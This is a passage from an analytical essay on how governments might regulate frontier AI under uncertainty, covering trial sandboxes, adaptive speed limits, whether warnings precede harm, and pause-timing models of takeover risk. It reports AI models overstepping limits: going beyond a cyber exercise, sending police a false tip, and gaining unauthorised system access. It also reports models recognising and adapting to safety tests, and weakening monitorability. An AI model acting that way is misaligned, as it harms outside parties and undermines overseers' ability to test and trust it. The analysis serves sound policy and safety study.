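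Regulators already use trials of this kind, also called sandboxes, although they differ from the sandbox Acemoglu and Lensman propose. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Guerreiro and colleagues give Project Glasswing as an example from frontier AI. Under that project, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. No regulator required this, and none could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model more widely.

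Their treatment of irreversible release is less satisfactory. They give the second period no weight, so a trial has no value and the regulator only compares the expected benefits with the expected harm. But a trial can be reversible even when the release is not, as in the earlier example of hosting a model before releasing its weights. The trial is then more valuable than usual, because it is the last chance to act on what people learn.

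Small trials also have limits. A trial with a few thousand users could reveal that an AI model gives bad medical advice, but not what happens once most hospitals depend on it. Small trials also may not contain the damage from loss of control. In Gans's economic model, 1% of the adoption does 1% of the damage, but a single escaped copy of an AI model could do damage out of all proportion to the size of the trial. A cap on the number of users does little to limit that risk, and security around the trial matters much more.

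### A limit on speed

Developers often learn things that regulators do not. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that learns privately while scaling up a technology and can stop at any point. The regulator does not know how quickly the developer is learning, or whether it is learning anything. The paper finds that a fixed fee combined with a hard quota gives the best protection against the worst case. The developer pays nothing extra for further work up to the quota, so it has a strong incentive to stop if it gets bad news, and it must stop at the quota whatever it believes.

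The quota protects against "weak optimism". If the harm would come as a single disaster, each stage without one makes the developer slightly more confident, just enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. A tax that rises steadily with the scale of the technology does not reliably prevent this, and in the model there is no limit to how badly society can do as a result.

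In that paper, people learn only as the technology grows. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people also learn as time passes. The two kinds of learning can interact, since some side effects may become visible only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. In the model, the level of the technology cannot fall.

The recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses only what it knows to work out how quickly it would raise the level if it controlled the technology itself. That path becomes a cap on the developer, which may choose any level below it and pays no tax. The regulator changes the cap for later periods when it receives new evidence.

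An invented example shows how to find the cap. A technology can be at level 0, 1 or 2. If it is safe, it brings society 1 a year at level 1 and 2 a year at level 2. If it is dangerous, it costs society 1 a year at level 1 and 12 a year at level 2. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and public tests will settle the question after one year. Over two years, without discounting, the choices are worth

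start at level 0 = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8,

start at level 1 = (0.9 − 0.1) + (0.9 × 2 − 0.1) = 2.5,

start at level 2 = 2 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 12) = 1.2.

The cap is therefore level 1 in the first year and rises to level 2 if the tests show the technology is safe. A developer that received all the benefits but bore only a quarter of the harm would go straight to level 2 if it could.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer may be learning and however much more it likes risk than society does. In the example, a developer with no private information goes up to the cap, and society gets the same 2.5 as if the regulator were in charge. If the developer has privately discovered that the technology is dangerous, it stays at level 0, and society avoids a loss of 2. The developer cares less about harm than society does, so when it goes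 slower than the cap, society is at least as well off as it would be at the cap.

They also prove that the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will never later prefer to switch to a different policy. This matters because a developer who expects the regulator to give way may scale up early to force a change. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that offers the best guarantee. A government could adopt it without binding its successors, but the theorem assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same. A new government with different aims, or a legislature under pressure from lobbyists, could still abandon the limit.

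The guarantee also takes the regulator's initial estimate of the danger as given. In the example, a regulator who put the probability below about 4% would allow level 2 immediately, and one who put it above 33% would allow nothing in the first year. People who disagree about the risk from frontier AI would therefore disagree about the limit.

The proofs also require that the developer know at least as much as the regulator and always favour more expansion than society does. A company that held back a useful product for fear of lawsuits would break the second condition. The regulator must also be able to measure the level of the technology and stop anyone who exceeds the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

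Koh and Sanguanmoo are not calling for an immediate slowdown. In 2023 a group of public figures signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that this seems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Their paper is dated June 2, 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Hindsight is also a weak test of a precaution. In the wild-land example, waiting is the better plan, but it looks like a mistake afterwards in the 80% of cases where the land proves ordinary.

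### Extinction, rivals and the stage before adoption

None of these models describes human extinction well. Acemoglu and Lensman measure a disaster in lost output, assume that people are indifferent to risk, and let the economy keep growing afterwards. They note that existential risk may not fit this framework. In Gans's reversible case, people who discover that AI is harmful go back to living without it, which is possible only if they survive the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for catastrophic harm, but they assume that people survive into the second period and learn the results of the trial. Economic Policy's summary applies Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay only to "non-existential risks," and the case for learning by use needs the same restriction.

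The models also have a single government and no foreign rivals. Gans points out that countries can learn from each other's adoption of AI. Each then has a reason to let the others go first, and the world may experiment too little. Competition gives countries a reason to adopt sooner, because a country that waits may fall behind. Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent work on international competition, but their own results concern one country. They say that harms that cross borders call for cooperation.

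For frontier AI, the most important omission from Acemoglu and Lensman's model may be the difference between developing an AI system and adopting it. In their model, the new technology improves at the same rate and the disaster comes on the same date whether or not anyone uses the technology. Slower adoption only reduces the number of sectors that are stuck with it when the disaster happens. So their argument for delay is about economic dependence on AI, and it gives little guidance on whether companies should train stronger systems.

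Gans quotes the 2023 letter and treats it as a call to pause adoption, but it asked for a pause in training, which would affect learning very differently. If developers stopped training stronger models while people kept using the existing ones, society would gain experience with systems whose abilities were not increasing. Pausing adoption while training continued would mean that models grew more capable and people outside the companies had less experience with them. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept future frontier models for internal use, that would have some of the same effect as a pause in adoption.

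Koh and Sanguanmoo come closer to covering both stages, because the level of technology in their models can stand for research or for deployment. But each model has only one level, so it cannot represent a company that trains a powerful AI system and then studies it for months before anyone else can use it. The Hugging Face break-in began at that stage. OpenAI learned what its systems could do by building and testing them before any customer had adopted them, and the test itself caused the harm.

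## Whether warning would come before the harm

A government that waits for evidence before regulating AI is counting on a warning. It can prevent the harm only if a dangerous system gives some sign of the danger, somebody notices and understands the sign, and lawmakers respond in time.

The earlier comparison found that waiting was better than acting now if the avertable share was above about 0.38, but it assumed that the government was certain to learn whether the danger was real. With a share of 0.8, waiting was worth 24 and acting now was worth 5. Suppose instead that the warning and the legal response both come in time only with probability w. Waiting is then worth 24 × w, so the government should act now if w is below about 21%. For waiting to work, a warning sign must appear, someone must notice it, and the government must respond in time. If each step has a 60% chance, w is about 22%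 and waiting is slightly better, but if each has a 50% chance, w falls to 12.5% and acting now is better.

### When a quiet period is reassuring

No loss-of-control catastrophe has occurred so far. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a real danger would have been to show itself by now. If p is the probability of danger at the start and d is the chance that a real danger would have shown itself, then after a quiet period

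probability of danger = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d).

If the initial probability of danger is 20%, then 200 of 1,000 such cases are dangerous. If nine in ten dangerous cases would have produced a warning by now, 20 of the 200 have produced none, and neither have the 800 safe cases. The probability of danger when no warning has appeared is therefore 20 in 820, or about 2.4%. If only one in ten would have produced a warning, 180 dangerous cases remain without one, and the probability is still about 18%.

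| Chance that a real danger would have shown itself | Probability of danger after a quiet period |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% |

Two people can therefore start from the same estimate, watch the same uneventful year and end up far apart, without either making a mistake.

A longer quiet period is stronger evidence only if each year offers a fresh chance of discovery. With an independent 10% chance every year, 22 quiet years would bring the probability down to 2.4%. But the silence may have the same cause every year. For example, models may be too weak to do noticeable harm, or may behave well whenever people are watching. In that case the later years add very little evidence.

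A regulator may also not know how visible the danger would be. In that case, a quiet period mostly rules out dangers that a waiting government would have caught anyway. Suppose the regulator thinks the chance that a danger would be visible is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. After a quiet period, its estimate of the probability of danger falls to 11%, and nine-tenths of that remaining probability belongs to the case where danger usually stays hidden.

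### Tests that models recognise

Developers and governments also test models for dangers, which should make them more likely to find a real one. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

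If the runs were independent, an evaluator who ran the exercise once would have had about a four in five chance of seeing nothing wrong. With ten runs, that chance would have fallen to about one in ten. So repeating a test can reveal behaviour that a single run would miss.

Repetition helps much less with the problem mentioned earlier, that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). METR (2026) had already raised the problem in March, as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes.

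A model that identifies a situation as a likely test may still behave as it would otherwise, so identifying the test is not in itself evidence of danger. But a model that behaves well only during tests would produce the same good results. Good results can therefore accumulate while the chance of exposing a well-hidden danger stays low.

Monitoring models during real work would be the natural substitute, but it is also getting harder. Developers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

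### Reassurance that expires

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR's reviewers agreed in October, as their best guess (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They based their judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

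The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers' doubt about the methods matters more for timing than their agreement about the risk. If a method would probably give the answer "low" whether the risk was low or high, that answer is weak evidence, and the reassurance has to come from what people know about the models' abilities.

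Weak abilities are a good reason to think that a model is safe, but that reason stops applying as models improve. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance of trying if it can, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The overall risk is 0.1%. If its successor has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk is 5%. Years of safe experience with the weaker model would have taught people little about its inclinations or the safeguards, because it almost certainly couldn't have caused a catastrophe whatever it tried.

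METR's reviews over the past year show this kind of reassurance getting weaker. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on the "limited capabilities" of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic's own case relied on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

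A month later, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR was less sure where the limit lay. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

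*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", and that its best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the scores to be informative. Once a model passes the hardest available test, evaluators cannot easily tell how close it is to becoming dangerous.

This matters less if abilities grow smoothly, because people can then extrapolate the trend. METR considered Mythos 5 roughly on trend. But Anthropic says relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. If they do, an assessment that was correct for one model could be badly wrong for the next.

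### How long it takes to notice

Even an obvious failure can go unnoticed for some time. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

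The false homicide tip from Anthropic's AI landed in spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the case alongside others in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw or worked around restrictions on data, some of them involving government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair. But the false tip was a crude failure with no attempt at concealment, and the people affected still didn't learn of it for more than two months.

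Another failure took about seven months to find. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

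Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. This is fairly good evidence that there were few others of the same kind, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would have found all four only one time in sixteen. But Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and the scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so the search could not rule out a failure that left no such signs.

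Somebody also has to interpret the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company, says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Legislators can therefore read METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the evidence for them. Those conclusions may be enough to justify a voluntary precaution, but they are a weak basis for an expensive law that the industry opposes.

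### Whether the law could respond in time

Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers take years. AI can change a great deal in that time. In 2025 METR found that the length of task AI agents could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human, doubled about every seven months. If that continues, agents will handle tasks about 11 times as long after two years and 35 times as long after three.

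The delay in noticing a failure adds to this. If people take seven months to discover a failure, as Anthropic did with the January incident, and a legislature takes two years to respond, then by the time the law passes, agents can complete tasks more than 20 times as long as they could when the failure occurred. Task length measures usefulness rather than danger, and the doubling time may not hold, but a law written around the failure could easily be out of date by the time it took effect.

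Winter and Bullock add that institutions tend to misjudge exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year, fast enough to nearly double in three years.

Britain gives some idea of how far law currently lags behind evidence. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI has three years' experience of testing frontier models, but it is still working with companies on best practice that might later inform formal standards, and it says it is not seeking to make anything mandatory.

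Governments can do some things faster. Less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president described incidents across the industry (Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing shows that news of small failures reaches lawmakers quickly, but a hearing does not bind any developer.

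### The case that warnings work

Supporters of waiting can point to the same events as evidence that the system works. The organisations responsible disclosed the incidents, and none came close to a catastrophe. If more dangerous failures resemble these and develop gradually from them, people will have plenty of warning.

The repairs were also quick, and none required a new law. After reporting the Mythos 5 incident in August, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By October 1 it could resume most of this work, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. Anthropic announced changes within about a month of disclosing its first three incidents, and later switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it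 could confirm that its monitoring worked.

However, fixing the conditions that led to an incident is easier than fixing the model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to Anthropic's models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models, so people had noticed the warning signs beforehand. The models still acted on those tendencies when the security failed.

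Outside evaluators are also gaining access to developers' internal models and systems, which should make it harder for a developer to miss or ignore a warning. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it a wide range of confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff company hardware, workspace and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

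Critics doubt that METR's evaluations amount to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator. They matter less if its job is only to spot and report danger, which mainly requires access. An evaluator without authority can still raise an alarm, but it cannot make a developer stop, and if the developer withdraws its access, outsiders lose that source of warning too.

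### Observations that would favour each view

The disagreement is partly about facts that people could check over the next few years.

| What to observe | Evidence that warning would come in time | Evidence that it would not |
|---|---|---|
| How people discover failures | Monitors catch them within hours or days | Investigators find them months later, or by chance |
| Behaviour in tests and in real use | Tests predict how models behave afterwards | Models that pass tests behave worse in real use |
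| Why evaluators rate the risk as low | Safeguards work even against highly capable models | Evaluators still rely on models being too weak |
| How failures grow | Serious failures follow smaller ones of the same kind | A serious failure has no recognisable forerunner |
| Response to a warning | Binding rules change within months | Only voluntary measures change |

The late discovery of a failure is more informative than the number of failures reported. That number could rise because models are behaving worse or because companies are searching harder, as Anthropic did when it went from searching 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. It could fall because models have improved or because people are missing more failures.

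Evaluators could also measure detection directly by adding known failures to a set of transcripts and counting how many the monitors find. If the monitors found most of them, a lack of warnings would be more reassuring about failures of that kind, but not about kinds that nobody had thought to include.

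## Very large losses and the danger of delay itself

If a fatal danger might come without warning, a government cannot rely on learning more and then changing course. Some authors therefore focus on worst cases instead of option value. Alongside his principle for irreversible harm, Sunstein proposed the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should take special precautions against worst-case scenarios when a catastrophe is possible.

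He bases it on two ideas. The first is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives, yet many people would dismiss it as a small risk. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to correct that mistake. The second is the distinction between risk, where people can attach probabilities to outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot. If nobody can say whether the chance of extinction is 0.01% or 10%, a regulator cannot calculate an expected value and needs some other rule.

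### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin, the strategy Tokson defends, is one such rule. If the worst outcome of unrestrained AI development is extinction and the worst outcome of regulation is a decade of lost progress, maximin favours regulation, however unlikely extinction is.

Tokson applies the rule only where the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial and regulation would reduce it. Deciding which risks are trivial requires a probability. He thinks experts can estimate one by splitting extinction into steps: people build an extremely capable AI, its goals conflict with human goals, and humans die out as a result. For the last step, he points to invasive species that wiped out native ones. But multiplying rough guesses gives a very wide range. If each step has a probability between 20% and 60%, the product is between 0.8% and 22%. A regulator who trusts that range can calculate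 expected values and hardly needs maximin.

A more serious objection is that restraint could also end in extinction, for example if AI would have stopped a pandemic or a disaster caused by some other technology. Both policies then have the same worst outcome, so maximin does not favor either. Sunstein accepts a related limit on his own principle, that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

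Supporters of restraint can reply that a delay gives up much less than a ban. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and advanced AI would halve it. A one-year delay then adds only 0.05 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if the extra year reduces the extinction risk from AI by more than that. A permanent ban, by contrast, would raise the chance of extinction from those other dangers over a thousand years from 39% to 63%.

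### How much risk growth can justify

AI could also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones modelled a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

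A small calculation with the same ingredients shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. When the planner switches it off, both the growth and the risk stop. A planner who cares about how people live after that should keep the AI running as long as

growth rate > yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With these numbers, the planner should stop when the multiple reaches 10. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another increase in income.

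| Relative risk aversion | Value of a year of life at the start | Years the AI runs | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times yearly consumption | 70 | 50% |
| 1 | 6 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 3 times | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 6 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1 or 2 | 10 times or more | 0 | 0% |

Two planners who agree completely about the danger could therefore differ in the risk they accept, one accepting 33% and the other only 4%. In the fourth row, even unlimited wealth would be worth only a sixth more than life today, so no rate of growth could justify a risk above 14%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a similar divide. When relative risk aversion is above 1, their planner accepts very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner accepts much more risk, and the faster the growth, the more it accepts.

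Jones found that the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also reduces mortality, because another decade of good health may add far more to a rich person's life than a tenth car would.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom bases his whole case on mortality. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI that cured ageing could save most people still alive when it arrived. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without such an AI and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, an immediate launch lengthens the average life if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

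That figure compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait while researchers make the system safer, they should usually launch at a much lower risk. Let p be the initial risk, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (2.5% and 0.07%). Then

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results.

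| Fall in the remaining risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

Bostrom's death rate before launch is too high for short delays. He gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years, but most people die late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the best delay in the second row would be about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch 6% instead of 19%. (The true answer lies somewhere between, because today's population will grow older while it waits.)

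He also finds that the delays change only modestly if people value each additional year of life less than the one before. His main test uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical value in health economics. That is far below 1, the level at which Growiec and Prettner's planner becomes so cautious, though his figure applies to years of life and theirs to consumption.

Bostrom's most important assumption is a moral one, that only people who are alive now count. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and he notes that even very long delays can then be worthwhile in theory. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

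His calculation may still describe how some decision-makers think. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. So better safety techniques might not always reduce total risk, because they could persuade such people to launch AGI sooner.

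### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Delay can also be dangerous because of the AI systems that already exist. In a 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard. State hazard grows with the time spent at a given level of capability, since a deployed model has more chances to do harm the longer people use it. Step hazard is added each time a developer trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

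Suppose existing models carry a state hazard of 1% a month and the step to the next generation carries a hazard of 5%. A developer that takes six months to get there accumulates a hazard of 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.11), or about 10%. If the developer takes twelve months, the total hazard is 0.17 and the chance is about 16%. A pause postpones the step hazard, but the state hazard keeps accumulating in the meantime.

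Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, growth can lower the total risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and making society rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. Slowing growth below that rate leaves people poorer and less safe.

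This argument is a good reply to the assumption that slower is always safer, but it does not show that faster AI development is safer. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner considered an acceleration of all technology, which speeds up the solutions along with the dangers. They allowed for exceptions, such as extreme policy failures or cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk. Both could apply to companies racing to build one technology faster than governments can respond.

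Whether a pause helps depends on what people do with it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives a test. Suppose a developer pauses and then follows the same path as before, with more safety knowledge. The pause lowers the risk if

monthly safety progress × hazard still ahead > monthly hazard of standing still.

In the example, the hazard still ahead is 0.11, and pausing for a month adds 0.01 of state hazard. A pause without useful work therefore only adds danger. If a month of safety research removes 8% of the hazard ahead, the gain is 0.0088, which is less than the 0.01 added by pausing, so the developer should keep going. If the research removes 15%, the gain is 0.0165 and the developer should pause.

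Gan finds one exception, which arises if a developer's computing power keeps growing during the pause. The developer can then move through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spend less time at each. In his main scenario, a one-year pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. But this assumes that the hazard of each step depends only on how far the developer advances. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, moving faster could increase the risk.

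### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 people who work for frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare, together with other countries, to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to control how fast it advances. The following week, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four ways for the United States to start alone:

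- Stop improving frontier models for a time and use all computing power to serve customers.
- Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers (70%, for example) and for published safety research (25%).
- Allow companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research.
- Cap the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

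The group considers the cap the best option in principle, because the other three limit speed, which is only a rough proxy for danger. But the cap is also the hardest to carry out, since it relies on subjective estimates that companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse. A limit of 1% a month is extremely loose by other industries' standards. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

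Gan asks whether a government could promise to limit both monthly hazard and delay. Gan's regulator must commit to a rule before finding out how much protection safety research provides, whereas the adaptive speed limit described earlier deals with uncertainty about how dangerous a technology is.

His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. The developer divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The monthly hazard is

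(state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger of every later model.

The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job 17.2 months. The rule allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a permitted delay of 12. If research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the job would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit. Meeting both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity.

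A practical rule must also account for building the stronger models. Gan proposes that the developer put all its computing power into safety research for a year, then repeat its original path exactly one year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so repeating the path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't settle whether any rule would work. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe under the plan is 8%. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed assumes research at full productivity, and would be higher with weaker research.

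Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, and they get nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, a plan with 7.5 months of initial learning would reduce the loss to 4.1% and also leave a risk of about 8%.

The ceiling alone provides much less protection than these results suggest. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would face a 77% risk. The replay plan has a far lower risk because its hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time.

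### Judgments in place of measurements

The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which supposed "for the sake of example" that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that a system of risk caps could reduce this to about 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a year's pause at the start, and calculates from it that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way, so the whole scenario depends on a figure derived from two guesses and Gan's assumption that a year's pause would have the same effect as the risk caps.

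Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe much lower, at 5% to 10%. His 57% and 69% thresholds stay the same at those levels, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion.

The share of five-year services lost under the replay plan is less stable. It would rise from 13% to 43% if development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, because customers would get nothing until month 48.

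The scenario also assumes that developers obey the rule and that assessors can measure the hazard. The earlier evidence that models recognise tests makes the second assumption doubtful. A rule that fixes shares of computing power is easier to check, but the AI Futures Project warns that regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work on stronger models. It proposes making companies publish their safety research, so that a company that passed off work on stronger models as safety research would help its competitors.

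### How a rival limits the pause

The 12-month limit on delay represents the time before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies would have fewer American models and methods to learn from.

Gan's formulas show how much depends on that estimate. With a six-month limit, safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as assumed for any rule to work, and at least 91% as productive for the replay plan to work. The limit also applies at every stage of development. A developer that fell 18 months behind and then made up the time would still have broken the limit, because the rival could have overtaken it in between.

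A pause might lengthen the lead if companies used it to improve their security. The AI Futures Project argues that a race to superhuman AI with today's security could hand the result to China. If a rival would catch up no matter what the leader did, the earlier objection to unilateral restraint applies.

Bostrom sees an advantage in a voluntary pause by a leading company, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also become permanent. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful.

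His advice is therefore to pause late, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Once a sufficiently capable system exists, researchers can study it directly, and he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then slower progress for about a year.

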